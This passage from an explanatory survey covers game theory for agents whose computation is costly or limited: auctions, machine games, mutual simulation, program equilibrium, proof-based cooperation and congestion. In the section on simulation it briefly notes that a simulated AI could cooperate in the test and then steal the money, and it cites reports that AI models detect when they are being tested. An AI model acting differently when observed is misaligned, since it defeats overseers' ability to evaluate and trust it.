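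Larson and Sandholm also showed that if neither firm knows who will propose, some cases have only mixed equilibria, in which firms choose at random what to compute. Suppose a coin toss at the deadline picks the proposer, and each firm has two steps of computing. A firm's own plan is worth 10 after one step and doesn't improve after that. The joint plan is worth 24 after one step and 30 after two.

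Whichever way a rival confidently expects a firm to spend its two computing steps, the firm does better by spending them differently. If the rival expects the firm to spend both steps on the joint problem, the rival will offer nothing, so the firm should secretly spend one step on its own plan. This loses the firm 6 if it makes the offer but gains it 10 if it receives one. If the rival expects the firm to have its own plan, the rival will offer 10. The firm gets that 10 whether or not the plan exists, so it should spend both steps on the joint problem.

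In the equilibrium where both firms behave alike, each spends both steps on the joint problem with probability 2/7 and otherwise divides them. With probability 3/7, the firms fail to pool because the proposer risks offering nothing to a receiver that has its own plan. Each firm earns 12 on average, but would earn 15 if both could commit to the joint problem.

### Bidding for something of unknown value

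A deliberation equilibrium is a set of strategies, covering both what to compute and how to bargain or bid, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, Larson and Sandholm looked for such equilibria among bidders who have to compute what an item is worth to them. These bidders can compute for as long as they like, but every step lowers their payoff.

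In a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders who know what the item is worth to them should simply bid that amount, so they need not think about anyone else. This changes when finding out the value is costly. Suppose firms A and B are bidding for a warehouse. It is worth 20 or 60 to A, which can find out for nothing. It is worth 0 or 40 to B, which must pay 4 to find out. B can also pay 1 to compute A's value. All values are equally likely, and B has three sensible options:

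- It can bid its average value of 20 without computing anything. It wins only if A also bids 20, and then pays 20 for something worth 20 on average, so it gains nothing.
- It can compute its own value and bid 40 if the value is high. It gains 20 in one case out of four, which averages 5. After paying 4, it is left with 1.
- It can compute A's value and go on to compute its own only if A's is low. Half the time, it pays 4 for an even chance of gaining 20, which is worth 6. That averages 3, and after paying 1 for A's value, B is left with 2.

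B therefore does best by computing its rival's value first, which lets it avoid the larger expense when it has no chance of winning.

Bidders may still need to do this in an English auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains, even though they can watch each other drop out. A stays in until the price reaches 20 whether its value is low or high, so B can't learn A's value by watching before then. If A drops out at 20, B wins before it can compute whether the warehouse is worth that much. B therefore has the same three options before the price reaches 20. Larson and Sandholm found that bidders in an English auction may compute each other's values, but only if at least two of them face uncertain results.

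They compared this with a setting where computing is free but limited by a deadline. The table shows whether bidders compute a rival's value in at least some equilibria.

| Auction | Free but limited computing | Costly computing |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey, one item | No | Yes |
| English | No | Yes |
| First-price (sealed bids; winner pays its own bid) | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch (price falls until someone accepts) | Yes | Yes |
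| Generalised Vickrey, several items, uncertain results | Yes | Yes |

The difference matters in a Vickrey auction. If B's steps are free and the warehouse is the only item for sale, B can do no better than use them to work out its own value, since knowing A's value wouldn't change its bid. If B pays for each step, knowing A's value helps it decide whether to keep computing. With several items for sale, even free steps have other uses, because B has to decide which items to value.

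### What no auction design can guarantee

Computing a rival's value uses up effort without improving anyone's valuation of the item for their own use. Larson and Sandholm (2005), in *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, asked whether better rules could prevent it. They considered mechanisms, sets of rules that turn the agents' actions into an outcome and payments, and defined four properties:

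- A mechanism is preference formation-independent if it takes no part in the process by which agents form their preferences. In particular, it doesn't solve their valuation problems for them.
- It is deliberation-proof if, in equilibrium, no agent has an incentive to spend its computing or information-gathering resources on another agent's valuation problem.
- It is non-misleading if, in equilibrium, no agent has an incentive to follow a strategy that would make others who observed it believe its true preferences were impossible.
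- It is strategy-dependent if every agent has two strategies that lead to different outcomes for some fixed choice of strategies by the others.

Larson and Sandholm proved that no mechanism has all four properties for every possible type of deliberating agent. A lottery that ignores all the bids, for example, has the first three but isn't strategy-dependent.

The warehouse auction shows where the conflict comes from. B wants to know A's value before spending computation on its own. If the rules keep A's behaviour hidden, B computes A's value. If B can see what A does, A has a reason to act as though its value were 60 when it is really 20, so that B gives up and A wins at a lower price. The auctioneer could avoid both problems by collecting the firms' algorithms and computing the values itself, but it would then be forming the bidders' preferences for them and would need enough computing power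 to do so.

The paper only outlines the proof of the general theorem. The theorem covers every possible type of agent, so it doesn't rule out mechanisms that work for particular groups. Larson and Sandholm suspected that the problem mainly arises when bidders differ in how easily they can compute. They suggested designing mechanisms for similar bidders, paying the bidders who compute most easily to value the item for everyone, or letting the auctioneer advise bidders when to compute. They didn't want to give up the non-misleading property because they considered it a weak requirement.

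In *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values*, Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2011) studied bidders who can investigate only their own values, which are independent of one another. In a sequential posted-price auction, the seller approaches these bidders one at a time with a fixed price, and each either buys the item or leaves the auction. If the seller offers B the warehouse for 20, B should pay 4 to learn its value and buy if the value is 40, which gains it 6 on average. Nothing about A affects this calculation, so B has a best strategy whatever A does. Thompson and Leyton-Brown also proved that in some settings, no other kind of deterministic auction in which losers pay nothing gives every bidder such a strategy. One drawback of posted prices is that B may buy the warehouse even though it is worth 60 to A.

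A bidder with a fixed offer seems to have no use for a rival's value when values are independent, even if it could compute it. But if values are correlated, the rival's value could be a clue to the bidder's own that takes little computation to get. Thompson and Leyton-Brown left correlated values for future work.

### Paying for the program

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) extended the idea that computing can lower a player's payoff to cover games in general. In a machine game, each player chooses a program, which determines their action. A player's payoff depends on everyone's actions and on the complexity of the programs, which can mean running time, memory, length or the difficulty of finding a program.

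In their opening example, a player is asked whether a long number is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. Under standard game theory, the player should compute the answer, however long the number is. In a machine game, the player should pass when computing the answer would cost more than the extra dollar a correct answer earns.

Reducing players' payoffs according to the computation they use can leave a game with no equilibrium. In ordinary rock–paper–scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time. Halpern and Pass subtracted 1 from the payoff of a player whose program always makes the same choice, and 2 from the payoff of one whose program randomises. Before these deductions, at least one action does as well against any given opponent as any random mixture. A player who randomises could therefore gain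 at least 1 by switching to that action, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both players make fixed choices, at least one could switch and win, so no equilibrium exists.

The same charge on the bridge would remove the equilibrium in which both robots randomise, but not the two in which they take different routes. The delivery firms with the coin toss would have no equilibrium left.

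Halpern and Pass proved that an equilibrium always exists if randomising is free and the players mix over a finite set of programs. When it isn't free, an approximate equilibrium may be good enough. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and the only source of randomness is a fair coin. No fixed number of tosses gives a probability of exactly 1/3, but a program can toss twice, assign an action to each of three of the four results, and toss twice more if it gets the fourth. If it stops after 10,000 tosses, its choices are so close to even that an opponent can gain almost nothing from the difference.

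### How costly counting can support cooperation

In Halpern and Pass's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets −5. When the players know they will play N rounds, the standard equilibrium is to defect in every round. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither can gain future cooperation by cooperating in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

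Tit for tat is a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The best response to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2. But a program has to keep track of the round number to do this. Halpern and Pass charged α for using memory and gave tit for tat the opponent's last move as an input, so that it needed none. They also multiplied the payoffs in round m by δ^m, where δ is between 0.5 and 1, so that later rounds count for less. With more than two rounds, both players using tit for tat is an equilibrium if

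α ≥ 2δ^N

With δ = 0.9, defecting in the last of 20 rounds gains 0.24, so a memory charge of 0.25 is enough to prevent it. In a 10-round game, defecting in the last round gains 0.70, and the same charge is too small. Defecting earlier doesn't help, because a gain of 2 in one round brings a loss of at least 6 in the next. A program without memory could defect at random, but it couldn't time its defection for the last round.

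If using memory lowers only one player's payoff, that player still uses tit for tat in equilibrium, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. The player who can use memory without a penalty therefore has an advantage only in that round.

A suitable choice of charges could explain almost any behaviour, as with Alaoui and Penta's effort costs. Halpern and Pass proposed testing this explanation by showing players how many rounds remain. If players then cooperate less, that would suggest that counting takes effort.

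### Limits without charges

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) contrasts two traditions. In the one started by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, using computation lowers a player's payoff. In the one started by the mathematician Abraham Neyman, players have limited computation, but using it doesn't lower their payoff. Both often model a player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its action, and the other player's action determines which state comes next. Tit for tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

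Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that a limit on complexity can make cooperation rational even when the limit is very large. In a 100-round game, for example, an automaton needs 100 states to cooperate with tit for tat for 99 rounds and defect in the last. With fewer states, it must return to an earlier cooperating state before the last round, and then it repeats the same moves and never defects. So if both players have at most 99 states, neither can gain by abandoning tit for tat.

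The limit on states can also exceed the number of rounds. Neyman proved in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that cooperation remains possible in long games if one player's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. In some of the cooperative equilibria, the players must remember a sequence of random moves, which takes up many of their states. Halpern and Pass doubted that such complicated strategies explain why people cooperate.

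In Rubinstein's *Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1986), players choose machines to play for them. Each player maximises average payoff over infinitely many rounds and, among machines that achieve that maximum, prefers the one with the fewest states. The choice of machine must also remain optimal at every stage of the game. Under these conditions, full cooperation can't be the outcome. If both players use tit for tat, neither machine ever enters its defecting state, so one player could drop it and save a state. The other could then defect without punishment.

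Charges for computation can therefore support or undermine cooperation, depending on what they apply to. Halpern and Pass charge players for the counter they need to cheat in the last round, while Rubinstein's players also avoid a charge by dropping the state that punishes cheating. Under Neyman's limit, players lose nothing by keeping that state.

Limits on computation can also remove equilibria. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) describes a game in which two players compete to solve more puzzles than each other. The puzzles are easy to set but hard to solve, and each player may use any program whose running time grows no faster than some power of the puzzle size. Whatever program one player chooses, the other can choose one that runs longer and solves more, so the game has no equilibrium, not even an approximate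 one. The proof assumes that sufficiently hard puzzles exist, as much of modern cryptography does. The paper compares this contest to Bitcoin mining, where miners keep buying more powerful hardware to compete with each other.

A fixed limit on steps doesn't always guarantee an equilibrium. Halpern and colleagues describe a game in which players first need to randomise and then receive a bonus for having more steps left than their opponent. Randomising uses steps, so this game has no equilibrium either.

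### Who computes the equilibrium?

All these models share a difficulty: agents may not have enough computation to find the equilibrium. In the bargaining model with uncertain results, Larson and Sandholm's bound on the time their algorithm needs to find the proposer's best strategy is proportional to

(b₁ × b₂ × b₃)^(T^2)

where the b's are the largest numbers of branches at any point in the three performance profiles. With two branches each and only five steps to allocate, this comes to 8^25, or about 4 × 10^22. The bound may be far above what a typical case needs, but a firm that has to ration five steps of route planning can't rely on that.

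Responding well to a simple program can also be harder than running it. Chen and Tang (2015), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, studied programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in time polynomial in the number of rounds. They proved that deciding whether any strategy can earn at least a given total against such a program is NP-complete. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) proves that in many repeated games, some programs have no computable best response.

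However, agents with limited computation may not need to find a best response among all possible strategies. Chen and Tang showed that limits on computation create new equilibria, because a pair of programs can be stable when every profitable change would take more computation than the players have. This explains why players might stay in such an equilibrium, but not how they would find it.

Halpern and Pass acknowledged that in their model, running a program lowers a player's payoff but working out which program is best does not. They argued that the model suits players with enough experience to know how the programs perform. Firms that bargain every week might have that experience, but two agents meeting for the first time would not.

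Halpern and Pass also pointed out that the charges can include the effort of searching for a better strategy. If a designer publishes a good strategy that anyone can copy, a player has no reason to search for one that gains 1 when the search lowers the payoff by 2. An approximate equilibrium then becomes an exact one. To cover players who do search, they proposed giving each player a few familiar programs, plus one that generates more. The player would still have to decide when to stop searching, so this brings back the regress in metareasoning.

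A more practical solution is to choose rules that make the best strategy easy to find. The receiver in the bargaining model only has to work on its own routes, and a bidder facing a posted price only has to compare that price with its own value. Neither needs to know how much anyone else has computed.

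## When is it worth simulating another agent, and can two agents simulate each other?

Simulating another agent means running its program, or a copy of its decision process, to learn what it will do. This is the most direct way to predict an agent that is a program, and it removes the need for a tree of nested models. But it takes computation, and whoever chose the program may have expected someone to run it.

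### Simulating an agent before trusting it

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to learn the other's action before choosing their own. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble share. If it defects, Bobble takes everything. The table shows the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

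| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts Bobble** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts Bobble, it does better by defecting. She expects this and walks out, so both earn nothing.

Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, and Alice can pay a programmer 7 to run it and see what it will do. If she always did this, Bobble would always cooperate. But then she could save the 7 by trusting Bobble blindly, and Bobble would go back to defecting. In the equilibrium that makes both better off, each side therefore randomises, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent:

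1. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. By defecting, it earns 150 if she trusts it blindly and 0 if she simulates, because she then walks out. The two options are equal when she trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6. She simulates the other 5/6 of the time.
2. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice earns 25(1 − d) − 100d on average by trusting blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 by simulating. These are equal when 100d = 7, so d is 7/100.
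3. Alice's average payoff is 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, and Bobble's is 25. Both would have earned 0 without simulation.

The old outcome is still possible. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, Alice expects to gain at most 7 from finding out what Bobble will do, so she walks out without simulating.

When Alice randomises between simulating and not simulating, the information she gets from simulating must be worth exactly what it costs, so the net value of this computation is zero. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this holds in every equilibrium where the simulator simulates only some of the time. Here, simulating saves her 100 in 7% of cases, which is worth 7, the same as the cost. But if she therefore never simulated, Bobble would always defect. She benefits because the prospect of simulation changes what Bobble does, and the formula for the value of computation leaves out this benefit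 when it takes the other agent's behaviour as given.

Making simulation cheaper doesn't necessarily make it more common. Alice must simulate 5/6 of the time at any price between 0 and 20, because the price doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. Above 20, the programmer costs more than she could gain. If the price falls from 7 to 1, Bobble's defection rate falls to 1%, and Alice's average payoff rises to 23.75.

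### Who gains from simulation

Simulation that takes little computation helps both players when only a lack of trust keeps them from cooperating. Kovařík and colleagues considered games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium without simulation if the simulated player could visibly commit to an action first. They proved that, barring certain ties in the payoffs, such a game gains a new equilibrium that both players prefer to all the old ones if simulation takes little enough computation.

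Only the simulator can gain in a purely competitive game, but in other games the simulated player may gain at the simulator's expense. If the delivery robot always simulates its rival, the rival can choose the bridge, knowing that the robot will see this and take the ring road. The rival then has 8 minutes to spare and the robot has 4, minus the time it spent simulating. Kovařík and colleagues found that in games like this, paying the simulator to simulate removes the equilibrium that favours the simulator.

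Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose two partners can start a business that will earn each of them 100. One of them protects the money with a four-letter password. The other can leave the money alone or guess the password. A correct guess would raise their payoff to 200, and a wrong one would send them to prison. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a guess would almost certainly be wrong, and the partnership is safe. But if the second partner can simulate the first one's choice of password for less than 100, they will simulate it and steal the money. The first partner expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

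All these results assume that the simulated agent either can't tell it is in a simulation or can't react to this. Otherwise, Bobble's AI could cooperate in the simulation and steal the money afterwards. Recent AI models often suspect they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Alice also has to know that the program she simulates is the one she will deal with, since Bobble could give her fake code.

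### When the other agent tosses its own coins

Kovařík and colleagues' 2023 model also assumes that simulation predicts the outcome of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, so simulation shows only the probability of each action. In the paper's trust game, Alice can lend 100 to Bob, whose robot either cooperates, which earns Alice and Bob 20 each, or takes the 100. Simulating the robot costs Alice 2.

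Suppose Bob's robot always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating. He can continue lowering the rate until trusting the robot no longer gives her a positive return, which happens when

20p − 100(1 − p) = 0

or p = 83.3%. At that rate, Alice breaks even by trusting the robot, so she has paid 2 for nothing. She therefore never simulates, and since Bob's robot would always defect if she trusted it blindly, she walks out. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues proved that this kind of simulation can't help in any game where the robot sees Alice's move before acting.

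Giving Alice a safer option can help if the robot can't distinguish it from full trust. Suppose she can trust Bob partially, which earns each of them 10 if the robot cooperates and otherwise transfers 25 from her to Bob. She now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or 88.2%. Bob won't go below that rate, because he earns much more from full trust. At 88.2%, Alice earns 5.9 from trusting the robot, which is enough to pay for the simulation.

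In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates with probability 9/29 and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. She earns about 3.4 on average and Bob about 17.2, so both do better than if she walked out.

Private randomness can also protect an agent's secrets. If the business partner picks the password with a random number generator that nobody can predict, simulating the partner shows only that all 456,976 passwords are equally likely, so the partnership is safe again.

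### Programs that run each other

So far, only one agent could simulate the other. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other's program as input and then chooses an action. This resembles Halpern and Pass's machine games, except that the programs can read each other and computation usually doesn't lower anyone's payoff. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

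In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either defects by taking $1 or cooperates by giving the other $3. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a single round. His program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets $3. If one player submits a different program instead, that player gets at most $1. But one extra space in one of the copies makes both programs defect.

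A program that responds to the other program's behaviour instead of its text would avoid this. The obvious design is to run the other program and copy what it does. If both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) fixes this by making the program cooperate with a small probability ε, without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, the program simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Each level of simulation now has a chance of stopping, so the chain eventually ends in a cooperative move, which each program copies back up the chain. Researchers call such a program ε-grounded. It resembles tit for tat, with nested simulations in place of earlier rounds.

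The average number of calls is (1 − ε)/ε, or roughly 1/ε when ε is small. A lower ε therefore takes more computation but gives less away to programs that always defect. Such a program earns its own $1, plus another $3 with probability ε.

| ε | Average number of calls | Average earnings of a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | $2.50 |
| 0.1 | 9 | $1.30 |
| 0.05 | 19 | $1.15 |
| 0.01 | 99 | $1.03 |

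Defecting earns less than cooperating in this game if 1 + 3ε is less than 3, which holds for any ε below 2/3, so a single call on average can be enough. Cooperation takes more computation when there is less to gain from it. If cooperating gave the other player only $1.10, ε would have to be at most 1/11, which means at least ten calls on average.

These are averages, but an agent with a fixed budget also has to plan for long chains. At ε = 0.05, about one decision in 20 takes 59 calls or more. Filan said the back-and-forth calls are wasteful because they produce nothing new. Oesterheld replied that a program could inspect the code first, detect that every level copies the next, and skip to the result.

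Mutual simulation works here because copying is a good response to cooperation. On the bridge, however, each robot wants to do the opposite of its rival. Suppose each robot immediately takes the bridge with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other and best-responds to the result. Each robot's overall probability of taking the bridge is then 1/(2 − ε), or 51% at ε = 0.05. Because each robot draws its own random numbers, the simulated rival can easily choose differently from the real one. After an average of 19 calls, each robot can expect 4.47 minutes to spare, slightly less than the 4.5 it could expect if each chose its route by tossing a coin. If both could see the same coin toss, they could use it to agree on who takes the bridge and average 6 minutes.

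With three or more agents, grounded programs may never finish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a program which simulates two others with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. At ε = 0.05 that is 1.9 new simulations, so the tenth layer alone would contain about 613 simulations on average.

One way to let programs simulate each other without running forever is to give them all access to the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats this count as its time step in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates every program at all earlier time steps by giving each one shortened copies of the list. At step 0 a program acts without simulating anyone, so the process always ends.

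Simulation can still take a lot of computation. If three programs start at step 10 and run every simulation afresh, each makes 4^10 − 1 calls, over a million. But only 30 of the simulations are different, one for each program at each earlier step, so a program that stores its results could do far less work. With the shared list, these programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation can't always do this.

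### Proving instead of running

A program can also predict another by proving something about its code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none gave a correct argument at first. Most expected both searches to fail. In fact, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that would be true if they were provable. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline the argument:

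1. Construct a sentence that means "If the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate."
2. If the agents can verify the sentence, they can also prove that they will cooperate.
3. FairBots cooperate when they find such a proof. So if they verify the sentence, they cooperate, which is what the sentence claims. The sentence is therefore true.
4. This reasoning is itself a proof of the sentence. The agents can find it, so they cooperate.

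The two programs don't need the same code or the same limit k. If the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit a FairBot by defecting. But the same logic can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues considered programs that cooperate unless they can prove that the opponent will defect. With a large enough k, two such programs each prove that the other will defect, so both defect, even though they seem more generous than FairBots.

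Searching for proofs can take far more computation than simulation. If a program tries every string in alphabetical order, each additional character multiplies the work by the number of symbols. With 50 symbols, there are about 10^34 strings of 20 characters, and useful proofs are much longer. Critch and colleagues replied that the designer can choose the search order. A program that tries the right proof first finishes in a fraction of a second, whereas a grounded program with a small ε still has to make its calls. Choosing the order works best when designers know roughly what the other program will look like. If the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its behaviour, but another program can still run it.

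Designers don't all have to choose the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a grounded program and a FairBot-like program cooperate with each other. The grounded program copies its opponent, so it is easy to prove that it will cooperate if the opponent does.

### Can agents that predict each other all be right?

Programs in these games can read each other's code, but agents often have only each other's past actions to learn from. Two results show why rational players can fail to learn to predict each other, even if they start with open minds. Economists had hoped that such players would learn to do this and so arrive at an equilibrium.

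Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considered two players who know each other's payoffs and play the same game forever. Each starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them by the rules of probability, and chooses a best response. His 1996 working paper illustrates the problem with matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Suppose each player thinks the other will always show heads, always show tails, or choose at random every time. Each can then learn which of the three the opponent is using. The best response is to wait for the opponent's first move and then exploit it in every later round. But this strategy isn't one of the three, so each player does something the other had ruled out.

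Adding more strategies to the list doesn't help. A player needs a more complicated strategy to exploit what it can learn about a longer list of opponents, and that strategy again isn't on the list. If the list includes every possible strategy, no player can learn to predict them all.

Nachbar's theorem requires the list to be "neutral". For example, it can't depend on the payoffs, it must treat the players alike, and if it contains a strategy, it must also contain simple variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. The list of all strategies below some complexity limit usually qualifies. The theorem applies to games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any alternative), as long as the players care little enough about the future. In some games, including matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors, it holds however patient they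 are. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that an important class of games, including coordination games, can avoid the theorem's conclusion if players need to be able to learn only optimal play, rather than every strategy on the list.

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a result that holds whatever the players believe and however they learn. The players in their model don't know each other's exact payoffs, which are drawn at random from a continuous range once, before play begins. After that, everyone sees every action.

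In matching pennies, two players can't both correctly predict each other's moves with certainty. If one is sure to show heads, and the other predicts this and responds with certainty too, one of them would do better by switching. At least one player must therefore randomise, and a perfectly rational player randomises only when both options have exactly the same expected payoff.

Suppose a player who wants the coins to differ gains 1 by winning with heads, gains 1.07 by winning with tails, and loses 1 otherwise. Heads and tails are equally good only if this player thinks the opponent will show heads with probability 200/407. The prediction depends on the moves so far, and only a finite number of histories are possible at any point. If the payoff is drawn at random, there is zero probability that any of these histories produces exactly the prediction that makes heads and tails equally good.

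This version of the argument covers players who care only about the current round, but Foster and Young proved that in some games the problem remains for players who look ahead. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't shrink to zero. The players are forecasting probabilities, which is easier than guessing each toss. The argument depends on exact optimisation, so it doesn't apply to a player who randomises whenever two options are nearly equal. An outside observer may see more regularity than the players do, since the long-run share of heads can approach its equilibrium value while the players' forecasts for the next round remain wrong.

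### Agents that predict themselves

Nachbar's players fail because their strategies lie outside the set their opponents consider possible. Players learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain what economists call a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to what is actually the case.

An agent that considers every program can still have trouble modelling another agent like itself. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment, with higher probabilities for simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But no program can compute what AIXI does, so the environments it considers don't include one that contains a second AIXI.

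Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues described in 2015, solve this problem in theory. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle can answer at random, which avoids contradictions. For example, suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 1/2 and a random answer is allowed. Agents with such an oracle can compute best responses to others that use it, and those best responses remain in the set of programs that all the agents consider possible.

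Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. AIXI treats its own decisions as separate from the world, whereas these agents consider possible universes that include themselves. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, so their predictions of each other become consistent. They describe this as infinite-order theory of mind. The agents don't work through the orders one at a time, because the oracle's answers already take into account that everyone is predicting everyone else.

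This doesn't contradict Foster and Young. A belief can give positive probability to only as many universes as a numbered list could hold, and a continuous range contains more payoffs than that. An agent with randomly drawn payoffs may therefore not be on the list.

An agent that predicts its own actions can treat its own choice as evidence about others. Raileanu and colleagues' agents also used their own decision process to interpret another player, but they assumed that the other player was like them. The agents in this framework learn how similar others are to them. Their starting beliefs favour similarity, because a shorter program can describe a universe with two copies of one agent than one with two unrelated agents.

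This can change what an agent does. Suppose it plays the game with the $1 and the $3, and thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability s. It expects 3s dollars if it cooperates and 1 + 3(1 − s) dollars if it defects, so cooperating is better when s is more than 2/3. Against an exact copy, it earns $3 by cooperating and $1 by defecting.

Many decision theorists reject this reasoning. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only the effects of its choice. Its choice doesn't affect what its copy does, and defecting earns $1 more either way. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. They argue that an agent facing its copy will never see one of them cooperate while the other defects, so it shouldn't plan as though that could happen. They therefore replace Nash equilibrium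 with "embedded equilibria", in which each agent chooses the best response given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. They prove that their agents' behaviour converges to an approximate embedded equilibrium.

Consistent predictions don't guarantee a good outcome. If two programs each copy what the oracle predicts the other will do, the oracle will be right whether it predicts that both cooperate or that both defect. Filan noted that the result depends on which oracle the programs use.

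No computer could run these agents, because weighing every possible universe would require endless computation and no program can do what the oracle does. The framework is therefore an ideal for mutual prediction. It can't serve as a rule for dividing a computation budget, because its agents get every answer without using any computation and never have to decide whether predicting a rival is worth the time. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that today's AI agents resemble theirs in one respect, because the models behind them learn to predict both actions and observations. But such a model covers only a limited range of possibilities, and the proof of consistent prediction applies to it only if that range includes the agents it meets.

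## What does theory say happens to a shared resource when everyone predicts everyone?

An agent that shares a server or a road with hundreds of others has no oracle, but it may only need to predict how many will turn up, as with Sonu and colleagues' protesters. This is hard because the number depends on what everyone predicts it will be.

### A forecast that defeats itself

The best-known example comes from *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994). Every Thursday, 100 people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that holds about 60 comfortably. They would rather stay home than go when it is crowded. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many people came in earlier weeks.

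If everyone forecasts 40, all 100 go, and if everyone forecasts 80, nobody goes. When everyone shares a forecast and acts on it, their actions therefore make it wrong, however good the forecasting method.

Arthur simulated people who each had 6, 12 or 23 simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance always settled at 60, although the rules in use kept changing. On average, about 40% of those rules forecast more than 60 people and the rest forecast fewer. Arthur suggested that this balance corrects itself. If 70% of the rules forecast a crowd for a while, only 30 people would come, and people would start to trust rules that forecast about 30. Regular cycles also disappear, because people who notice a crowd every third week stay away that week.

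This only works if the rules differ enough. If every rule forecast fewer than 60, all 100 people would come every week.

Even if attendance averages 60, the bar can also be overcrowded on many evenings. If each person went with probability 0.6, independently of the others, attendance would exceed 60 in about 46% of weeks. When people randomise in equilibrium, going is no better on average than staying at home, just as the bridge was no better than the ring road, so the bar makes nobody better off.

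### Two servers and a late report

Suppose 100 agents each send one job per round to server A or server B, and each server can handle 60 jobs. Every agent sees last round's loads and picks the server that was less busy. If A had 60 jobs and B had 40, all 100 agents choose B. In the next round they all choose A, then B again. Each time, the chosen server is overloaded and 40 jobs have to wait while the other server stands idle.

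Deeper reasoning doesn't help if everyone does it. In Mu and colleagues' A/B game, agents with the same order of reasoning still choose the same server, and each further layer of reasoning only moves them all to the other one.

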